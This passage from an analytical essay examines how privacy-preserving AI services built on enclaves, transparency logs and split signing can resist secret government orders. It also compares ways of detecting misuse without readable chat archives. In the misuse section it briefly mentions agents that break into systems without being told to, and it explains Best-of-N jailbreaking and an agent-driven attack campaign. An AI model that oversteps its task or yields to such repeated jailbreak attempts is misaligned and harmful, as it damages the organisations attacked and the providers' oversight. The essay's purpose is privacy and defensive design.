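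The claim about evidence is weaker than the claim about cost. Altered software leaves a public record, but a physical attack may leave none that a user could see. Public code can also hide problems, since the flaw in Venice's encryption went unnoticed for months even though volunteers were actively reviewing the code.

### When the chip maker is ordered to lie

Enclaves separate the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, as Schneier, in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes. This gives an authority another company to approach. Anyone who can certify a chip's keys can, as Gloria Z explains, produce valid reports about any software without even having the chip. An order could work like this:

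1. The authority orders the chip maker to certify a new key as if it belonged to a genuine chip.
2. The authority, or a company working for it, sets up an ordinary server that records prompts. The server uses the key to sign a report saying that it runs the approved software in an enclave.
3. The user's app follows the signature back to the chip maker's root key, finds nothing wrong and connects.
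4. Someone also has to send the user's requests to that server. This usually means a second order, to the AI provider or to a company that carries its traffic.

No order compelling a chip maker to attack its own customers is publicly known. *Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) says it is probably safe to assume that chip makers would not attack their customers indiscriminately, but that nobody can ignore the risk completely. A chip maker could accept a secret order aimed at one suspect much more easily than a general attack. In the United States, it could object that it has no close connection with the matter, since closeness of connection was a factor in the Supreme Court's 1977 ruling on recording dialled numbers. It is unclear how much weight that objection would carry.

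A public list of approved chips makes the false key harder to use, because the invented chip would have to appear on it. If the chip maker instead copied the identity of a listed chip, two different keys would have certificates for the same chip, and an app or auditor that kept the certificates could spot the duplicate.

Apple requires attestation from two independent vendors for the servers it rents. This protects users only if something ties both reports to the same machine. In the TEE.fail experiments, a genuine Nvidia report from another computer passed because the Intel processor's report was false. Intel and Nvidia are also both American, and Gloria Z thinks an international agreement on AI probably could not rely on chip makers all headquartered in one country. Open chip designs, such as OpenTitan's, would let outsiders check how the hardware works, but not who has copies of the keys.

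### An audit procedure

An auditor can do most of the following with public information and an ordinary customer account. The procedure starts with what the live service sends, because an auditor can't tell from even a perfect design whether someone left a server in test mode.

1. Fetch a fresh attestation from the live service, with a new random number, by the same route that a user's app takes. Repeat this from several accounts and places, since a valid report from one server proves nothing about the one next to it. A gap would be a report without the random number, a server that sends no report, or an account that gets different software from the rest.
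2. Compare the signatures with the chip makers' root keys, and the firmware version with the current security notices. The version should come from the signed certificate, and debugging and test modes should be off. The chip maker's own label is not enough, because Unmitigated Risk records that in 2022 vulnerable machines still counted as trusted months after researchers had disclosed their flaws.
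3. Compare each chip's identity with the provider's published list. A gap would be an unlisted chip, one chip with two keys, or a CPU and a GPU that nothing ties to the same machine.
4. Fetch the public log and the source code. The software in the attestation should match an entry in the log, and anyone who builds the source code should get the same hash. An entry whose code never appears is a gap, even if the provider has a good reason for the delay.
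5. List everything the enclave reads after the chip has measured it, including settings, device lists, model files and system prompts. Any item that could change where the text goes, and that neither the hash nor a later check covers, is a gap of the kind Trail of Bits found.
6. Follow every key from the moment a device creates it. For each one, write down which machines handle it and whether any of them could replace it unnoticed. A reviewer who had done this for Venice would have found that its server could replace the key for the answers.
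7. List every way into and out of the enclave, such as control routes, logs, crash reports and web searches. Each should need a password or signature of its own, so that a single bug in a proxy isn't enough to let someone in.
8. Try to make the app accept a bad server. Offer it an old report, an unlisted chip and outdated firmware on a test network. The app should refuse to connect each time, and an app that only shows a warning has failed.
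9. Send canaries through the service for several months, including through any reseller. If someone uses one, a person or program has read text that should have been unreadable, even if every earlier step passed.
10. Save the reports, certificates and log entries with their dates, and repeat the procedure after every new release. If a flaw comes to light next year, these copies will show which servers had it and for how long.

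## Withstanding an order to change the software

An audit can show that a service doesn't store users' text, but the provider may later be ordered to release a version that does. For example, a secret order could require it to copy every future chat of one named customer to investigators. The service's design affects how many people would have to help carry out the order and who could discover it.

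### Designs in which the order can stay secret

On an ordinary cloud service, one engineer can comply with such an order in an afternoon by adding a rule that copies a customer's chats to a second file. A colleague who reviews the code might notice the same day, but the customer and outside researchers probably never will.

In an enclave without a public log, the provider has to write a new version of the software that sends the chats out. The chip measures this version correctly and reports a new hash, which the customer's app will reject unless it is on the list of versions the app accepts. But the provider maintains that list. It can add the hash, start one altered server and send the customer's requests there. Servan-Schreiber (2025), in *Encrypted ChatGPT?*, warns that without outside verification a court order could switch the protections off "with the end user being none the wiser".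 (His company, Tinfoil, sells a verifiable alternative.)

A careful customer who had saved the old attestations could see that the hash had changed. But the hash also changes with every routine update, and without access to the program, nobody can tell whether an update added a wiretap or fixed a bug.

### Adding a public log

If the app refuses any software version missing from a public log, the provider has to list the altered version there before it can read any chats. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* explains that the operator then has to commit to the entry permanently and publicly, but warns that logs are "useless without monitoring".

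Someone watching the log could see the new entry within minutes, but Apple's rules allow the program behind it to be published 90 days later, when an investigation lasting a few weeks could already be over. The provider could also run the altered version on a single server and route the customer's requests there, if it can recognise them.

A provider that runs its own log can also try to deceive people by showing the customer's app a copy that includes the altered version and showing everyone else a copy that doesn't. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) call this a split view in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. In a rollback, the operator presents an old but genuine copy. Each copy looks fine by itself, so someone has to compare them to detect the deception.

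### Independent witnesses

A witness is an outside organisation that makes this comparison before anyone relies on the log. The log's operator sends it a signed summary of the current entries. The witness checks that these entries extend the version it last saw, with nothing changed or removed, and then adds its own signature. The app accepts the log only if enough witnesses have signed the summary.

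*Named policies for Sigsum* (Rudberg, 2026) gives three out of five as an example of such a rule. To maintain a split view under that rule, the provider needs three signatures on each copy, or six in total. With only five witnesses, at least one would have to sign both copies, which an honest witness refuses to do. If the app needed only two signatures, the provider could show each copy to a different pair of witnesses, and none of them would know.

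Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed witness cosigning in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, partly because governments might coerce companies into signing altered updates for particular users. In their tests, about 8,000 simulated witnesses signed a statement in roughly two seconds, so speed is not the obstacle.

Finding independent witnesses is harder. Sigsum, a free logging system, published its first ready-made policy for real use with three witnesses run by three companies, but Rudberg points out that the companies share a parent, so one order to the parent might reach all three. Transparency.dev's *can i get a witness network* describes another working network run by a single operator. IPng's *Certificate Transparency* lists a testing witness, a staging witness and a production witness that is still under construction.

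Witnesses mostly can't judge what a program does, so if the provider openly logs its altered version, they will sign the log as usual. Syta and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but argue that exposure alone makes a secret attack riskier and a stolen or coerced signing key less valuable.

### Reproducible builds

Programmers write readable source code, which a compiler turns into the file a computer runs. A provider could publish clean source code but run a program containing a wiretap. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the published source gets exactly the same file, so an outsider can detect the substitution by comparing that file's hash with the hash of the program the provider is running.

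Building identical files from the same source code takes work, because compilers often insert details such as the time or the computer's name. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examined 115 enclave deployments and found that 91 per cent were not reproducible. Eighty per cent lacked the source code, a reference build to compare with, or both. So for most enclaves, an outsider who reads the source code has little assurance that the server is running it.

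An attested build is a less demanding alternative. The provider compiles the program inside an enclave, which signs a statement identifying the source code and the resulting file. *Kettle* (2026) compares the two methods and notes that an attested build shifts trust to the enclave's hardware. TEE.fail showed that attestations can be forged, and anyone able to do so could also forge the build record.

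Attested builds also suit companies that won't publish their code. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a scheme in which the source stays private and outsiders see only its hash. That would stop a provider from swapping the program after an auditor had approved the source. It wouldn't help if the provider put the wiretap in the private source and never showed that version to an auditor.

### Splitting the signing key and delaying updates

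If one company holds the whole key for signing updates, an authority needs to compel only that company. With threshold signing, several parties each hold a share of the key, and a set number of them, say three out of five, can produce a signature without putting the key together. If the five holders are the provider and four separate organisations, all in different countries, an order to the provider secures only one share, and the authority still has to persuade or compel two more holders.

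A quorum inside one company gives much less protection against an order to change the software. EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* (2026), an auditor's report on how Apple approves new servers for Private Cloud Compute, describes checks that need a multi-party quorum. This protects well against a rogue employee, but if all the parties work for Apple, an order to Apple binds them all.

Apple "retains complete control over PCC software" after its move onto Google's servers, so an order to change that software would still need to target only Apple. Apple has fought such orders before, which is an advantage, but a single defeat in court could be enough to force the change.

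Splitting the key has drawbacks. An urgent security fix has to wait for signers in several time zones, and governments could pressure them to withhold signatures from a good update. Signers also need the time and skill to read what they approve.

A compulsory delay would give researchers some time to examine an altered version before it receives any chats. The app could refuse any version until its entry and source code had been public for a week. But this would also delay fixes for known vulnerabilities by a week. An emergency exception would solve that, but an authority would ask to use it, so it should require more signatures than an ordinary release.

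### The app that does the checking

All these checks happen in the app, which the provider usually writes, and an altered app could send out each prompt before encrypting it. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, a post about Google's Android log, davek calls it "security theater" to log the cloud software without also logging the software on the device. That goes a little too far, since a cloud log at least forces the authority to have the app altered as well.

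Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* announced that every production Android app the company released after 1 May 2026 would have an entry in a public log, so that anyone could detect a "one-off" version made for one person. Google published tools for checking, but somebody has to run them, and the log covers only Google's own software. davek complains that Apple makes reproducible builds of iPhone apps impossible. The ACLU's *How Malicious Software Updates Endanger Everyone*, a guide for developers who fear such orders, criticises Apple for signing each iOS update for one particular device, because this makes targeting one person easier.

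App stores offer a little protection. *Improving the Trustworthiness of Javascript on the Web* (Rosenberg, Alkotob et al., 2026) describes them as a third party that gives everyone the same app. This prevents the provider from quietly sending one customer a different file, although an authority could approach the store's owner.

A chatbot in a web browser has no such third party, because the provider's server sends the program again each time the user opens the page. *Trust on Reload* (2026) notes that a coerced server can send code that steals the user's keys at any time and leave no trace. Mozilla's *Trustworthy JavaScript for the Open Web* (2026) describes an unfinished prototype, working in a test version of Firefox, that rejects code missing from a public log if the website has opted in. Until something like it is widely used, a provider that wants to withstand a modification order should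 probably not offer its protected mode in a browser.

### The same order against the full design

Suppose the provider combines an enclave and a witnessed log with reproducible builds, three-of-five signing and a week's delay. Anonymous tokens and a relay hide who sends each request. The same rules apply to the app and the server. The table shows what happens under this design when the provider is ordered to read one customer's chats.

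| Step | Who has to act | Who could notice | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write code that copies the chats | The provider's engineers | Colleagues who review it | Before release |
| Compile and publish it | The provider | Anyone who reads the source, or gets a different hash from it | When the source appears |
| Sign it | The provider and two other key holders | All five key holders | Before release |
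| Log it | The provider and the witnesses | Anyone watching the log | Within minutes |
| Wait a week | Nobody | Researchers examining the code | Before the first chat |
| Find the customer's requests | The provider, with the relay's help or by searching everyone's text | The relay's staff | From the first day of use |

The last step is awkward for the authority because it turns an order about one person into a search of all users' text. The alternative is to alter the app, which can identify the phone's owner, but everyone would receive the same altered app and could inspect it.

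### The arithmetic of non-targetability

An authority could avoid new software by physically breaking into one machine, which adds nothing to the log. Random routing limits what it would gain. If one machine in 1,000 is compromised, each request has a 999 in 1,000 chance of avoiding it. The chance that at least one of a customer's *n* requests reaches it is

1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance that at least one of a customer's requests has reached the machine is about 10 per cent after 100 requests, passes 50 per cent after 693, and reaches 95 per cent after about 3,000. A customer who sends 10 requests a day would take 69 days to reach 50 per cent. On a service handling 100 million requests a day, the machine would by then have read nearly 7 million requests, and on average fewer than one of them would be the customer's.

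A long conversation weakens this protection. If the app resends the earlier messages each time, a single hit exposes everything said so far.

Apple encrypts each request for a small group of machines, which could also make exposure more likely. If the group had 10 members and the authority could copy the encrypted traffic to its compromised machine, the chance that the machine could decrypt a given request from the customer would rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The chance that it could decrypt at least one would reach 50 per cent after 69 requests, or about a week. The authority would still need to work out which request came from the customer. Apple says that auditors can test statistically whether its load balancer chooses the groups fairly.

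The calculation applies only while few machines are compromised. If the provider installs altered software on every machine, every request reaches a compromised machine, and the protection has to come from the log and the signers.

### Orders that the full design may not stop

A gag order forbids the provider to tell anyone about the demand, but the provider can't remove an entry from a witnessed log without detection. If the order also forbade logging the altered software, the customer's app would reject that software. Gag orders may also restrict which employees can know about the demand. The ACLU suggests that even companies that keep their code secret should have a separate team reproduce their builds, so that the release team can't secretly carry out an order.

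A court might order the provider to sign the changed software. The ACLU advises companies to state publicly that their signature means an update contains no malware, whether or not a government asked for it. An American company could then argue that compelled signing forces it to make a false statement, in violation of the First Amendment. This argument could fail, so it's better treated as a supplement to split signing.

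The most worrying order is to publish a misleading version of the software that passes every check. A routine-looking release might add a "diagnostic" feature that sends slightly too much text out of the enclave. The source would still match the program, and the witnesses would still sign the log. As *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes, people who know which program is running must still trust that it behaves well. Four volunteer reviews missed an accidental flaw in Venice's code, and a flaw that an expert had tried to hide would presumably be harder to find.

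An authority could also ask the provider to leave a known bug unfixed for two months while investigators use it. Complying requires no new version, signature or log entry. Expiry dates force the provider to release a new version, but it can contain the same bug. The best protection is probably an outside researcher who knows about the bug and has set a date for publishing it.

Finally, a government can have the protected mode withdrawn, as happened to Apple's encrypted backups in Britain. The app should then stop and tell the user, because quietly switching to an ordinary server would give the authority the user's next chat without further work.

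### Whether this amounts to impossibility

For future chats, the full design mostly prevents the provider from changing the software in secret. Split signing comes closest to making compliance impossible, because the provider can't produce an acceptable update alone, but this protection lasts only as long as enough signers refuse. Chats that the enclave has already discarded are safer, because no later version of the software can recover them.

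Losing secrecy matters a great deal to an authority that wants to watch one suspect without alerting anyone. The suspect probably won't read a transparency log, but researchers and journalists might. An altered version would also affect every user, so a judge weighing whether the order is proportionate would have to consider all of them. A government willing to make its demand openly cares much less about secrecy and may ban services that refuse.

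Shiina and colleagues assume that a provider will avoid any breach its users can detect, because it wants to keep their trust. That is reasonable for a company acting freely, but one facing daily fines may decide to lose that trust rather than pay. A designer therefore shouldn't rely on the threat of embarrassment unless detection would also embarrass the authority.

Investigators can fairly object that non-targetability makes it harder to search one suspect than to search everyone, when courts generally prefer the narrower search. A government with a strong case against one person might respond by demanding a law requiring a general surveillance capability. I still think the design is justified for a service with millions of users, because a way to secretly target one of them would work equally well against a journalist. However, it does block some searches that a careful judge would rightly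 approve.

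## Detecting misuse without a readable archive

A provider that can't read its users' chats will miss some of the people who use its models to attack others. Most providers therefore keep readable logs for a while. Some have begun to replace these logs with software that scans the chats and passes on only a safety signal, a short alert that doesn't include the text.

### Attacks that show only across many requests

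The case for keeping logs is strong because an attacker can beat a classifier that checks one request at a time by splitting the work across several requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* gives an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A system administrator might ask either question.

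Attackers also use repetition. In "Best-of-N" jailbreaking, they send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one gets through. If each variation had a 1 per cent chance of working, an attacker who sent 300 would have a 95 per cent chance that at least one worked. A provider that discards every attempt cannot tell that the 300th came from the same person as the first.

AI agents can divide the work further. In *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, Pogorelec (2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each of the other agents may have received a task that looked like routine technical work.

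Logs can help innocent users too. A security tester's request may look criminal until a reviewer sees the earlier messages about the client who hired them. If a thief steals a company's credentials, the provider can notice unusual activity on the account. When researchers discover a new jailbreak, a provider with logs can find out who has already used it.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. The rule covered Mythos 5, which only approved customers could use, and Fable 5, the public version with more safeguards. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that classifiers can detect espionage and data extortion campaigns only by comparing many requests. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their chats. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention,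 including those that used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

*How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), advice to businesses from the research firm Forrester, pointed out that the rule overrode contracts customers had already negotiated, with no opt-out. Forrester also worried about government visibility, because a White House order had recently set up a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government before release. Ordinary warrants are a better reason to worry, since the scheme covered models and not users' text. If a customer had zero retention in May and used Fable 5 in July, a warrant could now produce up to 30 days of that customer's prompts.

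Banks and law firms had more practical objections. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that when a business adds a company that stores its data, it may have to notify all its customers and update their contracts. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and an Anthropic reviewer would not qualify.

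In an August risk report, Anthropic called the data retention requirement essential, though it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. On 1 September it announced an alternative, after what Willing (2026) describes in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* as pushback from enterprises. Eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor with zero retention until the alternative was ready, so Anthropic was evidently willing to go without the logs for a few months, at least for customers it trusted.

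The rule still applies to businesses without the alternative, and its wording is now looser. In June, Anthropic's staff could read a chat only if its systems had flagged it for "potential serious harm" or the customer had asked in writing. The current version, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, gives a flag for "potential harm" as one example of when reviewers may look. In June, Anthropic would keep a chat beyond 30 days if it was part of a safety investigation or the law required it. Now an automated flag is enough. This may only be redrafting, and Anthropic promises a tamper-proof record of every access in both versions. But the change shows how easily a company can widen access that depends on a policy.

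### A classifier inside the enclave

The most private alternative puts the classifier in the same enclave as the model. It could work like this:

1. The provider includes the classifier in the measured software, so any change to it needs a new entry in the public log.
2. The enclave decrypts the user's prompt. The classifier scores it, then scores the answer as the model writes it.
3. If a score is too high, the enclave refuses to answer or passes the question to a weaker model. Nobody outside has to know.
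4. To catch repeated attempts, the enclave keeps a count for each account, such as four flagged chemistry questions this month. It encrypts the count so that only enclaves running approved software can read it.
5. If the count passes a published limit, the enclave sends the provider a signal with the account, the type of misuse and its severity.

Fable 5 already does something like step 3 on ordinary servers. When its safeguards block a question about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model can answer instead. According to Forrester, Anthropic says this happens in under 5 per cent of sessions.

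Counting would work well against Best-of-N jailbreaking but would miss Houze's example, since neither question would be flagged. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who says that a system can't detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. To connect Houze's two questions, the enclave would have to keep summaries or the conversations themselves.

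Storing conversations, even encrypted, weakens the design. If approved enclaves can decrypt 30 days of text, a provider ordered to change the software could release a version that exports all of it.

Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds private infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that attestation and encryption can support strong safeguards without routine human access, but lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges. Appeals are difficult because a provider that has never seen the text can't easily judge whether its classifier was wrong.

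### Logs that the customer keeps

Anthropic's alternative to its 30-day rule is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The system, still in public beta, works as follows:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own cloud account, with its own encryption keys, access rules and audit log.
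2. When an employee uses the model, the prompt and response go into that storage. Neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
3. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this text for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons, or stolen credentials.
4. If they find a worrying pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses, and send it to the customer.
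5. The customer's own security team looks up the original text and decides what to do.

Storage, keys and fully automated review are separate options, so an auditor should check that the customer has turned on all three. The customer also has to pay for the storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must also staff the queue of alerts.

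An archive still exists under this arrangement, which Anthropic calls zero data retention. According to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*, customers must store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Under the older arrangement, a customer could choose to keep no record of its prompts. Now an investigator or an opponent in a lawsuit can demand a month of them from the customer. This could matter a great deal to a small law firm, though it changes little for a bank that already archives its staff's emails.

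Under its contract terms, Anthropic applies its two-year exception for flagged conversations "regardless of arrangement", which appears to include this arrangement. That seems inconsistent with the statement that it keeps no copies, so a customer should ask for a written answer before relying on either.

The design works best when the customer is the victim, for instance of a dishonest employee or a stolen password. If the customer is the attacker, a Safety Case only warns the attacker that its activity looks suspicious. Anthropic limits the arrangement to eligible organisations, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

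### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

In the system OpenAI previewed on 19 August 2026, the customer's text stays on servers the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store the text on its own servers, encrypted with the customer's key. Automated systems examine related conversations together and produce an alert. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

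OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who objects can look up the conversation and choose to share it in an appeal. This works better when the customer is the attacker, because someone outside the customer's company also learns of the problem. However, OpenAI accumulates records of which customers triggered which alerts, and an authority could demand them.

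Both companies promise that their personnel can't read the text, but the monitoring software can, and an authority could order either company to make that software copy what it reads.

Attestation could reveal such a change if the monitoring ran in an enclave with a public log. In its August announcement, OpenAI did not specify where the scanning would run, but it promised a technical white paper for September. Gogia thought the architecture was entirely feasible and saw verification as the difficulty.

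Neither system covers consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the data settings for personal ChatGPT plans are unchanged. Ordinary logs still store the conversations of consumers, who have the least bargaining power and are the most likely to type in their symptoms.

### Summaries and human reviewers

A provider can also study groups of chats without having staff read them. Anthropic described a system for this, Clio, in December 2024. A model writes a short summary of each chat, leaving out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and another model describes each group. Clio then drops groups with too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts might see a group described as "writing marketing copy" and how common it is, but not the conversations in it.

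Clio helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single chat broke the rules. Anthropic removed the accounts, so it could evidently trace a group back to individual accounts. Clio's input was also readable text. Clio limits what curious employees see, but an investigator could bypass it and ask for the stored chats.

Urania, a system that Google researchers proposed in 2025, adds differential privacy to summaries of chats, using random noise so that no single chat has much effect on the results. This gives users a mathematical guarantee of privacy, but it also hides a lone attacker. Such summaries can help a provider discover a new kind of abuse, but the provider then needs another tool to find the people responsible.

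A person usually has to read some of the material eventually, because human reviewers can recognise a joke or a novel that a classifier has misjudged, and someone has to answer for the decision to close an account. The table compares what each method reveals, assuming it works as its designers describe.

| Method | What leaves the system, and for whom | Who can change the criteria | What an order could obtain |
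|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day logs | Flagged chats, for approved reviewers | Anthropic | Up to a month of text, from Anthropic or the cloud company that stores it |
| Classifier in an enclave | Nothing, or a short signal for the provider | The provider, through a public release | Any signals, from the provider |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Safety Cases, for the customer | Whoever runs the monitoring (Anthropic, Amazon or Google) | Text and Safety Cases, from the customer |
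| Private Safety Processing | Full alerts for the customer, category and severity for OpenAI | OpenAI | Text from the customer, signals from OpenAI |
| Clio | Descriptions of groups, for analysts | Anthropic | Descriptions and any stored chats, from Anthropic |
| Human review | Flagged text, for reviewers | The reviewers' employer | Flagged text and reviewers' notes, from that employer |

### A million false alarms a day

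Suppose a service handles a billion chats a day, and one in a million is seriously harmful. A classifier that detects 99 per cent of the 1,000 harmful chats will find 990. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones, it will produce about a million false alerts, so roughly one alert in 1,000 will be real.

If a reviewer spent two minutes on each alert, the service would need about 4,200 people working eight-hour shifts every day. A second classifier with the same error rates could reduce the false alarms to about 1,000 and still keep 980 of the correct alerts, but only if the two classifiers made unrelated mistakes. Both would probably mistakenly flag a crime writer's questions about poison, for example.

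Counting each user's flags helps more. Suppose the billion chats come from 100 million people who each have 10 a day. Over a month, 26 per cent of innocent users would receive at least one false flag. About 360,000 would receive three or more, and only about 1,500 would receive five or more. An attacker who sent hundreds of forbidden prompts would soon pass five flags, and the provider would have stored only the count.

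This is the best argument for some kind of memory, but it wrongly assumes that false flags fall at random. They would concentrate on people whose work regularly involves alarming subjects, such as nurses, security researchers and crime writers.

False alarms also add to the surveillance risk because each one can leave a record. An investigator who demands one person's alerts may find an entry for "violent extremism" that was triggered by the person's questions while studying for a history exam.

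### Marlinspike's objection

Moxie Marlinspike, who runs the private chatbot Confer, thinks AI companies are monitoring the wrong thing. *Marlinspike says AI safety builds 'a machinery of mass surveillance'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in an October interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he described companies scoring everything users do for "badness" and sending the worst of it to human reviewers. He called the result larger and more efficient than any earlier surveillance system. He also thinks law enforcement should stay deliberately imperfect, according to the interview summary in Conversations with Tyler's *Moxie Marlinspike on Cryptography, Privacy, and Mass Surveillance*.

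The objection applies even if the companies have good motives. A government could repurpose a classifier that detects bomb-makers to identify people planning a protest, perhaps with only a new instruction.

A provider can publish its misuse classifier's criteria and use attestation to prove that it applies them. This works fairly well if the criteria are written instructions that anyone can read. But if they are encoded in a trained model's weights, a matching hash proves only that every user gets the same classifier. Someone could have trained it to react to one person's name, and testers would be unlikely to try that name.

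Publishing the criteria also helps attackers evade detection. Anthropic redacts some material from the public version of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. An independent auditor could inspect secret criteria instead, but users would then have to trust the auditor.

A second safeguard is a cap on alerts. If an enclave could release no more than 1,000 a day, a government that took over the criteria would learn about at most 365,000 cases a year. That would seriously hinder surveillance of a whole population, but it would not protect a dissident at the top of the government's list. The cap also forces the provider to choose 1,000 alerts from about a million, so auditors need to examine the ranking as well.

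The provider could also publish daily counts for each category. If alerts about extremism jumped from 50 to 5,000 in a week, journalists would ask why. But one extra alert about one person would go unnoticed, so caps and counts limit only mass surveillance. Protecting against secret targeting requires criteria that outsiders can inspect and that contain no names or account numbers.

Marlinspike's objection is strongest against ordinary consumer chatbots, which offer none of these protections in a form users can verify. It is weaker against Anthropic's system for businesses, which sends flags to the customer. Employees might reasonably dislike that system for another reason, since their employer now holds a month of what they typed.

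Marlinspike would rather monitor the models, and proposes training narrow models that each detect one kind of bad behaviour and using them to check the general ones. This seems well suited to agents that break into systems without being told to. It would do less against Houze's attacker, because a model that answers two innocent questions hasn't misbehaved. Checking a model during real work also means reading the conversation, although an enclave could do that and stop the model without reporting the user.

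### Reporting child abuse material

American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to police. This duty begins when a provider actually knows about the material. Under a 2024 amendment, the provider must then preserve the contents of its report for a year.

Congress let companies decide whether to search their users' files, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government forced a company to search, courts might treat the company as a government agent and exclude evidence it found without a warrant. An American order to add new targets to a safety classifier could raise the same problem. This would do little to protect users abroad, because other governments have different rules.

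OpenAI already sends the center far more reports than it receives legal demands. It sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. In the second half of 2025, governments asked it for the content of chats 75 times. Automated detection can give police much more information than individual orders do, in this case for a purpose that few people oppose.

If an enclave keeps everything secret from the provider, the provider may never learn of abuse that it would have to report. It would still comply with the law, but some abused children would go undetected. The enclave could instead compare uploaded images with a list of known abuse images and release only the matches. As with client-side scanning, users' protection from surveillance would then depend on who controls the list, so the enclave could accept only lists signed by several independent child-safety groups.

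### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 after its systems flagged it for violent content. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to tell the police. OpenAI decided the account didn't meet its threshold for doing so, which required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, and it contacted the police after the shooting.

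Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI to explain itself. The company said it had made its reporting criteria more flexible and would have reported the account under the new ones. It also found that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town.

Supporters of a duty to report often compare chatbot companies with therapists. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect anyone a patient seriously threatens. But a chatbot company, unlike a therapist, knows little about most of its users. Many people describe violent thoughts without intending to act on them, and a police visit to someone in a mental health crisis can itself end in violence. Some people will stop asking for help if they expect such visits.

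The base rate is a good argument against sending automated alerts straight to the police, but a weaker one in this case, because the chat had already been singled out from a billion others by the time the employees met. The police also knew things OpenAI didn't. They had visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, and once seized guns there and later returned them. A report might have changed how they judged the danger, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

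The case also bears on Marlinspike's objection. OpenAI widened its criteria because of public pressure, without a court order or new law. Many people who dislike surveillance would probably agree with this change, but similar pressure could lead to another change for a worse reason.

If OpenAI had used an enclave that only refused harmful requests, it would have had no readable text to discuss in June 2025. A private consumer service that wants to be able to warn the police needs a way to release readable text from the enclave. The enclave could release only passages that two classifiers agreed to flag, and only to a small team of reviewers. The provider could cap these releases, publish how many there were, and tell the user afterwards unless that would endanger someone.

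An order could then require the provider to hand over the released passages, including those from people the classifiers had wrongly flagged. The provider could no longer tell a court that readable text never leaves the enclave, but it could still say that the current software won't release a named person's chats and that changing this would require a new version in the public log.

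## When the government is the customer

An agency that has already intercepted a million people's messages needs an AI model to read them, not an AI provider's records. A provider that keeps all its users' chats private can still supply that model. In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought over whether a provider may attach conditions to such work, and what happens to a provider that insists on them.

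### The cost of reading a million people's messages

Agencies have long been able to collect far more messages than their staff could read. Suppose a million people each send 50 messages a day, with an average length of 30 tokens:

1,000,000 × 50 × 30 = 1.5 billion tokens a day

In 2025 Google charged 10 cents per million input tokens for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of its small models. At that price, a model could read everything these people write for $150 a day, or about $55,000 a year. Writing a 100-token note on each person would add $40 a day. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best public model, cost $5 per million input tokens, so the same reading would cost $7,500 a day.

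The agency would need about 8,700 people working eight-hour shifts to do the same work at five seconds per message. With the small model, it could read the whole American population's messages for about $51,000 a day.

An agency could scan messages with a cheap model, then run the flagged ones through a better model to catch mistakes. If the cheap model scanned 50 million messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the better model would have 50,000 false flags to catch each day.

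Surveillance law mostly restricts what agencies may collect, and labour costs once limited what they did with the data. American agencies can also buy location histories and browsing records from data brokers, often without a warrant. A model could combine these into a profile of every person in a city. A contract that allows "all lawful uses" could therefore allow a great deal of surveillance.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

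American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans, but not the mass surveillance of other people.

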